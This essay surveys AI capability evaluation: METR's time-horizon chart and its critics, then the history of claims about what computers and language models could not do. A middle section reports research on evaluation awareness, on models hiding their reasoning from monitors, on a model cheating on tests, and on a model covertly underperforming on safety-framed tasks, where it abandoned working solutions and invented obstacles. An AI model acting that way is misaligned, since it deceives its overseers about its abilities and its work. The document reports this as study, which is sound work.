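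AI models have continued to complete longer tasks when the answers can be checked. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with a doubling every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in METR's original chart.

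Some of that difference may come from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The November suite departs much further from the original.

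Agents did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. None was clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models struggle with open-ended tasks.

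These results identify abilities that the models have not yet shown, which was almost no longer possible with the old suite. But these abilities are harder to score. A program can score a thousand coding runs overnight, whereas a researcher has to read each proposed test and may disagree with a colleague about its worth. Developers also find it harder to train models on this kind of work, because reinforcement learning requires a reliable way to recognise success. That helps explain why agents trail experts here, but it does not show that they will continue to.

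### The cost of harder tasks

If leading models can do a week's work and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a suite would need month-long tasks within about seven months to keep up. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. About four people typically attempt each task, which would bring the cost to $32,000 even if all of them succeeded. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

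METR has therefore relied heavily on estimates of how long tasks take people. Of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite, people had been timed successfully on only five. The METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR consistently misjudges how long its long tasks take, it could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, because only recent models can do those tasks.

A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR's incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years. It predicts that making and timing tasks will get exponentially harder as the tasks get longer, while the results become less meaningful. Few jobs longer than 16 hours are self-contained. A month of real work usually involves colleagues, feedback and changes of plan, so a test that removes all of these doesn't measure the ability to do that work.

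One METR staff member had doubted that the capability team could keep up. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, they note that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested. Demonstrations like these take fewer resources than a full test suite and can raise the lower bound on what agents can do, but one impressive project doesn't show how often an agent would fail at others.

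### Do time horizons overstate what AI systems can do?

Critics of METR's chart mostly argue that it makes AI systems look too capable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replies to a forecaster who worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart. Marcus accepts that the model solved nearly all the tasks at the 50% level, but says that 50% is a low bar and that plenty of headroom remains if METR requires 80% or 95% success. Marcus adds that the chart covers only software.

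He is right about reliability. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was only about four hours. But METR's curve has only two parameters, so its 80% estimate partly reflects results at other success rates, and a model that improves on the hardest tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would be much harder. METR (2026) estimates that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, which agrees with the 3/*n* rule for runs without a failure. Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

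The extra headroom at a 95% success threshold also does little to show that a model can't do a task. A model that completes a dangerous task half the time has the ability, even if it does badly against the stricter standard.

Marcus's point about software is well founded, and METR agrees. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for its software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A 16-hour horizon in software is therefore not an estimate of what a model can do in a laboratory.

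In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the tasks themselves because they are scored automatically, rarely penalize a single mistake and take place in settings that change little unless the agent acts. METR had scored its longer tasks for "messiness", the features that make real work difficult, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. That figure covers models up to early 2025 and is now badly out of date, but the criticism of the tasks has held up better. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR's tasks average 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scores above 8, so even the messier half is not very messy.

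Witkin also estimates that around a third of the tasks from METR's largest source have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. METR timed only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from its staff's professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which could have encouraged them to work slowly, although it also paid bonuses for speed.

The best support for Witkin's complaint about realism comes from data on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, compared with about a working week on METR's new tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved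 writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's data were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because the people METR timed lacked the background knowledge of someone already doing the job, so they worked more slowly. The rest is probably because real requests are messy.

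So the chart is a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job an agent can take over. But the lower figures from inside companies are not necessarily upper bounds on capability, because they reflect the requests that busy employees happened to give agents, and someone who prepared a task carefully could get more. Success is also easy to check in software attacks, as it is in METR's tidy tasks.

Outsiders can't always examine such internal data. On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic based on 11 weeks that four METR researchers spent at the company. METR concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors.

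### Which parts of METR's chart hold up?

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian also reanalysed METR's data, without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, which predicted held-out results better than METR's method. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is not much harder for an AI system than one that takes a few minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

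*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) focuses on the human timings, which METR treats as exact while ignoring failed attempts. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because it implies that some tasks are harder for people than METR had assumed. Witkin's concern about slow workers points the other way, since they would make the horizons too long. A consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between two people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

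The rate of growth is therefore much better established than the horizon of any one model. That is enough for a forecaster, but an assessor who has to show that a particular model falls below a threshold needs that model's horizon, and an error of a factor of two could change the decision.

Extending the curve to tasks longer than METR has tried is also risky. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's records of individual runs to show that the curve fits more than one explanation of why success falls as tasks get longer. An agent might have some chance of going wrong in every hour of work, or long tasks might vary in difficulty, with some that the agent can nearly always do and others that it can't do at all. Running an agent repeatedly on the same task can help to tell these explanations apart. More attempts would help the agent greatly in the first case and very little in the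 second.

### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. This awareness doesn't necessarily lower a model's score, since the model may try harder, as students usually do when they know an exam has begun. It can even raise the score, because a model that works out how the scoring program operates has a better chance of exploiting it.

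Awareness is a bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model cheated less, METR would find it hard to tell whether training had made the model more honest or better at avoiding detection. It thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle this, and that assessors would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

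Assessors often read a model's chain of thought for signs that it recognises a test, such as a remark that a task looks artificial. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. AISI found no other method that can yet fully replace visible reasoning. When a chain of thought never mentions a test, assessors can therefore be less confident than before that the model did not recognise one.

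### Models that hold back

A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when told to. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that the model sometimes did worse work without being told to, and didn't disclose it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

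OpenAI measured the effect with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. The safety-framed score alone would have understated Astra's performance by more than a third. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored essentially the same under both framings.

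The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The study shows that a leading model's score can fall well below what the model can do, for a reason that people reading its work fail to notice. It did not test dangerous abilities, and it does not show that Astra was trying to make itself look harmless.

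OpenAI found the gap because Astra did better under one description of the work than under the other. A model that fell equally short of its ability under both would have shown no gap, so the 16% is only a lower bound. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations might recover the missing performance, as it did in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with password-locked models. But for a task that takes an expert a month, each demonstration would cost about as much as the human timings that METR already struggles to afford.

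## Which early claims about what computers cannot do were overturned?

Long before anyone had a capable machine to test, people argued about what computers could never do. By 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, computers had done several of the things said to be impossible. The original claims were often more careful than the versions people now repeat, and the reasoning behind them failed at different steps.

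### Lovelace on originality

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", because it carried out steps that people had already worked out. Later readers often add "only" to the second phrase and apply it to all computers. Lovelace was writing about one machine, and wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers. She also thought people might invent formulas, run them on the engine and get results they would not otherwise have thought of.

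Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that the engine could think for itself, but that lack of evidence did not show that no machine could. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that could think for itself, if such a machine is possible.

Turing also answered a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can write all of a program's rules without knowing everything that follows from them.

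In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Machines have been originating things for decades, if "originate" means producing something good that the programmers did not foresee. Lovelace's remark may still be true of every program if the word means acting without any human instructions at all, but in that sense the remark rules out very little.

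### Turing's list of disabilities

Turing collected other claims of the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X". His examples of X included having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream. People usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. Turing compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

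The people who made these claims wrongly generalized from a small, unrepresentative sample of machines to every possible machine. Turing attributed many of the apparent limits to the tiny memory of the machines in that sample. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare. He thought that criticizing machines for showing little variety of behaviour was just another way of saying that they had little storage.

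Turing separately addressed the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. A machine that works exactly as designed can still reach false conclusions, for instance by generalising from examples. He also gave an early description of what researchers now call sandbagging, in which a machine could give wrong answers on purpose so that an interrogator would not recognise it by its perfect arithmetic.

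Within a decade, Samuel's program showed that a computer could learn from experience, one of the items on the list of things machines supposedly could not do. Other items lasted much longer, and enjoying strawberries may not be an ability at all. Turing thought many of these objections were the argument that machines lack consciousness in disguise.

### Simon's forecasts

The optimists had a poor record too. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave an address in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He made four predictions for the next ten years.

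| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | None did by 1967. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Computers were already composing in 1957, but critics had not broadly accepted the results by 1967 |
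| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about programs | Some did, but not most |

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the evidence behind this confidence. One program had proved theorems in logic, another played checkers fairly well, and a few could play rudimentary chess. Simon and Newell admitted there were still very few examples. They extrapolated from easy cases to hard ones, much as Turing's sceptics had extrapolated from crude machines to all machines.

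### Dreyfus on chess and human skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's work, and he concluded that their attempt to simulate human intelligence was completely on the wrong track.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the field's predictions with its results. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a system that could use context to choose the right word. An admirer of a geometry program had claimed that it found a proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, in about 300 AD. Throughout the field, he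 saw early success on simple tasks followed by large promises and then stagnation.

Dreyfus began his explanation with how people play chess. Newell and Simon had recorded a player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that one of the opponent's rooks was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". A human player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so the player could not have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus thought the rest of the board influenced the player's attention from the fringes of consciousness.

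He argued that computers could only count out possibilities, and that the number of possibilities in chess grows exponentially. To finish, a program would have to ignore some moves, and it might then miss the best one.

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He thought computers could handle simple associations and simple formal problems such as checkers, but had little chance with complex formal problems such as chess and Go, and none with everyday activities such as using language. Significant progress in the last two areas, he said, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the brain.

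When Dreyfus wrote that no program could play "even amateur chess", he was describing the situation in 1965. People often remember him as saying that a computer could never play chess, but he accepted that one could in principle calculate a finite game like chess to the end. He was not consistently cautious, though. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near" and that only experiment could show how far better machines and programs would push it, but twenty pages later he wrote that "the boundary is near".

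### Where Dreyfus's argument failed

Two years later, Dreyfus lost a game to a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) recounts with obvious pleasure how he arranged the game. When a newsletter printed the game beside the remark about amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact and made no prediction. This was fair about the remark itself, but Papert pointed out that Dreyfus had also predicted no significant developments without a new kind of computer, and asked whether Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If it was, Dreyfus was wrong about chess, and if it was not, the supposed limit on computers might be above the level of most human players, and Dreyfus had no reason to call AI researchers deluded.

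Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, was a hostile critic of Dreyfus, but his main objection was sound. When one method failed, Dreyfus tended to conclude that no method would work. Dreyfus also ignored the size of the computer, so he had stated an upper bound on capability without a budget, in the sense used earlier. Even if a task was beyond the machines of 1965, a machine with a million times their capacity might do it.

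The computing budget limited how far ahead a chess program could look. Papert took 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a chess position. Looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, then produces 30⁶, or about 730 million, sequences. A machine that checks a thousand sequences a second needs more than eight days to check them all. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov on 11 May 1997, could check about 200 million a second and would need less than four seconds.

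Programmers had also found a method, called alpha-beta pruning, that lets a program skip some moves without changing its final choice. If one reply shows that a move is worse than an alternative, the program need not examine the other replies. In the best case, this cuts the 730 million sequences to about 54,000. The number still grows exponentially, as Dreyfus said, but the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

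Distillations' *Thinking Machines* describes Deep Blue's approach as brute force, guided by a grandmaster's advice on how to rate moves. The machine did not zero in on promising moves as people do. Dreyfus may have described human players correctly, but that did not show that a program had to play the same way to win.

### What Dreyfus got right

Simon's forecasts did not come true by the dates he gave, and Dreyfus explained why when most experts disagreed with him. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call his work "very prescient". In *AI prediction case study 2*, they also credit him with being right for the right reasons, for example about how badly computers would cope with ambiguity. They think his main mistakes were taking his conclusions too far and not foreseeing that researchers would develop new methods.

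Dreyfus's criticism of rule-based methods has held up well. He argued that a programmer cannot list every fact that might matter in ordinary life. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but the race may turn on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A program cannot check every possibility, and if it works from a fixed list, it will sometimes miss the decisive fact. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he developed the view that people handle such situations through bodily skills and a practical sense of what matters, rather than by following rules, even unconscious ones.

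Researchers spent much of the next two decades writing rules for medical diagnosis, language and common sense. The programs were useful in narrow areas but failed easily outside them. Computers later became good at translation and at recognising objects in photographs, mostly by learning from large numbers of examples.

Dreyfus came close to describing this solution. In his table of the four areas, he noted that people learn everyday skills from well-chosen examples, but for the kind of program that could handle such skills, he wrote "None". He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wondered whether anyone could design a computer that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. Dreyfus thought this would require a non-digital machine.

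Neural networks work somewhat as Shannon imagined, but they run on digital chips. Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. He dismissed simulating a brain because nobody knew the equations that describe one, and solving them would take far too long. He did not consider that a much simpler network, only loosely modelled on the brain, might be enough.

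He also proposed that people and computers work together, and wrote that a player who zeroed in and let a machine count out would be a formidable opponent. According to Distillations, Kasparov introduced a form of chess in 1998 in which people play with a computer's help.

### The perceptron theorems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described early AI as two rival schools, one that manipulated symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, and another that simulated the interactions of neurons and took learning as its model. The best-known argument against the second school came from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969).

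The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *θ* lets it compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

| First input | Second input | Required output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *θ* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *θ* |
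| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* |

The middle two rows imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so the sum exceeds *θ*, which contradicts the last row. No choice of weights satisfies all the rows, so training cannot find one.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that extract simple features from an image and then add them up. For example, such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one of its features depends on every point in the image. Their theorems are hard bounds that nobody has overturned.

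Many readers nevertheless took the book to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. A network with one extra layer can compute "exclusive or". One unit in that layer detects whether at least one input is on, and another detects whether both are. The output unit subtracts the second from the first. Researchers already knew in 1969 that networks with several layers could compute such functions, but they had no good way to train them.

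Minsky and Papert did not claim to have proved anything about training networks with more layers. They wrote that extending their subject to such networks would be "sterile", but called this an intuitive judgement and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's errors to adjust the weights in every layer. Their networks learned "exclusive or", among other things. Readers had wrongly extended a theorem about one design to a whole family of networks, and Minsky and Papert had encouraged them with a guess that proved wrong. A year before the book appeared, Papert had accused Dreyfus of much the same error.

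### Hofstadter on a program that only plays chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He said that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would have general intelligence rather than play only chess, and might say that they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. People sometimes quote his answer without this qualification, as a prediction that computers would never beat the best players.

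Hofstadter labelled this a speculation. It rested on the idea that excellent chess draws on abilities people use everywhere, such as seeing what matters in a situation, so nobody could build the chess skill without the rest. Deep Blue could only play chess. In 1996, after an earlier version of the machine won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not.

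He frankly admitted his error, though his admission leaves open whether people need to think to play chess. His guess was wrong because he assumed that abilities found together in people must also be found together in machines.

### The hundred-year estimate for Go

In July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat, the *New York Times* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut on Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. Hut said it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans, and that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every program of the time after a few months of learning. Later accounts often present this tentative estimate by one enthusiast as a consensus that Go would take a century.

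The reason was valid but limited. A Go player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, so checking every sequence of six moves at Deep Blue's speed would take about two weeks. Go programs also had no reliable way to score an unfinished position. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but the value of a Go stone depends on patterns across the board.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, only 19 years after Hut's estimate. People who built Go programs had also expected a longer wait. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs, guessed it would take about ten more years.

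DeepMind trained one neural network on positions from human games to predict strong players' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. A second network estimated the chance of winning from each position. AlphaGo searched mainly through moves that the first network rated highly, and used the second to help evaluate the resulting positions. In an earlier match, it had examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

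Hut was right that faster brute-force search would not be enough, but he was wrong to estimate the time needed as if no better method would arrive. AlphaGo's first network had 13 layers, and readers of *Perceptrons* had dismissed multilayer networks.

### Does a task need the human method?

Several of these arguments have the same form: people do a task in a certain way, computers cannot work that way, so computers cannot do the task. The conclusion follows only if no other way works, which Dreyfus and Hofstadter did not show for chess. Papert described this error in 1968, when he warned against assuming that machines must work the way our own minds seem to us to work in order to get the same result.

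Simon and Newell made a similar assumption. They expected to reach champion-level chess by discovering the rules of thumb that human masters use and programming them. Dreyfus denied that masters relied on such rules, and Deep Blue's victory did not settle the dispute.

When Deep Blue made a strange sacrifice in the first game of their 1997 chess match, Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened or that the machine had shown humanlike creativity. One of Deep Blue's engineers later explained that the program had failed to choose a move in time and had picked one at random.

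AlphaGo fits the pattern less neatly. Dreyfus had written that chess and Go called for "global intuition and detailed counting out", which fairly describes AlphaGo's combination of a network that suggests promising moves and a search that checks them. He may have been right about the general kind of process that Go requires, but wrong that a digital computer could not carry it out. AlphaGo's resemblance to human players has limits, however. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that its own network gave a human player about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing, and the move turned out to be excellent. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game without any human examples and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

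An argument that a model can't do something contains the same mistake if it relies on proxy tasks that require a human skill the model doesn't need for the real task. Someone who had tested whether Deep Blue could focus on an undefended rook could have concluded that it was no threat to Kasparov.

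## Which claims about what language models cannot do were overturned, and which have held?

Critics of language models have reused some of the arguments that people once made about chess, and several named a task that they said a model would fail. Models now do almost all of those tasks, but few of the critics think they were wrong. Some say they meant the task only as evidence about understanding. Others say they meant models trained on text alone, and that developers have since added images, tools and long chains of thought.

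### Pronouns and common sense

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed using such pairs to test whether a machine can think. The pairs are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published a similar example in 1972.

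The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A rule such as "choose the nearer noun" gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so on average it does no better than guessing. Levesque and colleagues also rejected sentences where word associations give away the answer, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant". They called the test "Google-proof", meaning that a huge collection of text would probably not help much. They argued that a program could beat chance only by working out what was happening in the sentence.

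For several years the results supported them. The best program in the competition scored 58% and nobody won a prize, according to the contest's official web page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. But *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that one transformer scored 72.5% in May 2019 and another scored 90.1% that November, close to the human score of about 92%. These models used no images or tools, but researchers had fine-tuned them on similar questions.

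Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the three people who proposed the test, helped write that paper. They accept that machines have beaten the test but deny that the machines had common sense. They think the mistake was assuming that a program must resolve pronouns the way people do. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for the test without solving the problem of understanding.

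In 2022 it was reasonable to suspect that a model fine-tuned on pronoun questions had learned little else. Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Leading models now do both routinely, though not without errors, so the suspicion no longer applies to them. In May 2026 Gary Marcus, a coauthor of theirs, pointed out that success at long programming tasks does not show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

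### A sum, a bear and an octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue for a more general claim, that a system trained only on the form of language, such as the characters on a page, cannot learn what the language means. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. A collection of text contains many examples of *e* but none of *i*, so in their view it does not contain enough information to learn how the two are connected.

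They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to predict how one islander replies to the other, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected words such as "stick" to the objects they refer to.

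Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2 in December 2019. One of its five answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the answers were seven, six, ten and five, and the other contained no number. They wrote that the arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 and that they would argue the same of "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

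The claim about arithmetic was wrong before Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. Given worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit additions. It had no calculator and learned only by predicting text, so it was a pure language model by their definition. OpenAI found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, so memorization does not explain the result.

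That last figure also counts against part of their reasoning. They argued that people keep finding new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. GPT-3 had instead learned something general enough to answer sums it had not seen. Text about arithmetic contains both questions and answers, and a system can learn how they are related without counting real objects.

Bender and Koller had prepared a reply to results of this kind. They discuss translation programs trained on separate texts in two languages, with no examples of matching sentences. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. One could make the same argument about arithmetic, or about the sensible advice on bears that chatbots now offer.

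The reply protects the claim about meaning, but if a system can translate, add and give good advice without understanding, an assessor cannot use its lack of understanding to predict which of these things it will fail to do. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but do not say how sensitive the test must be.

Their argument was also narrower than many readers assumed. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs, from records of successful conversations, or from programs that come with examples of correct inputs and outputs. Today's chatbots learn from images and human ratings as well as text, so the argument was not about systems like them. Bender is no less sceptical of them, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text.

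### An object on a moving table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a simpler example on Lex Fridman's podcast. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

LeCun had not tested this on a model. ChatGPT appeared that November, and users soon found that it answered the question correctly, although its underlying model had learned from text and human feedback. A model can work out such a fact from thousands of passages about plates on trays and passengers on trains, even if nobody states the general rule.

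Models went on to solve harder problems of the same kind. For *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version of GPT-4, which could not process images, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on top. The older ChatGPT suggested balancing the eggs on the nail.

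LeCun's broader argument does not depend on the table. In *AI And The Limits Of Language* (2022), LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argue that language is a compressed and very incomplete record of what people know, because speakers leave out most of what matters and listeners fill it in from experience. They conclude that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, even if it trains "until the heat death of the universe".

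LeCun later estimated that a four-year-old has received about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model of 2024 was trained on. The model trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, has received about 10¹⁵ bytes.

Byte count is a weak measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what the eyes take in is repetitive. People who are blind from birth receive far less data, yet they reason as well as anyone else. Still, the comparison shows that text is a small part of human experience, and some skills, such as handling soft objects, may be hard to describe in words.

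Browning and LeCun's conclusion may be true, but it applies to few of the systems that worry assessors, because developers train leading models on images too. LeCun has not accepted that language models refuted him. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how physical situations change.

### Planning with blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, tested his own claims more thoroughly than LeCun did. With Karthik Valmeekam and other colleagues, he gave models problems from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. GPT-4 solved about a third of them. The researchers then renamed the actions, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". This left the logic unchanged and would not affect an ordinary planning program. GPT-4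 solved almost none of the renamed problems.

Kambhampati argued from these results that language models retrieve plans similar to those they have seen rather than work out new ones. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) limits the claim to models working alone. It recommends a system in which a model suggests plans and a separate program checks them, so Kambhampati expected some systems that include language models to plan well.

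In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within days in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (LRM stands for "large reasoning model").

| Test | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blocksworld problems | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same problems with the actions renamed | Below 5% | 52.8% |

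The new model was still unreliable. It solved only 23.6% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, and it usually gave a plan even when a problem had no solution. A standard planning program solved all the ordinary problems in a fraction of a second each, and its answers were guaranteed to be correct.

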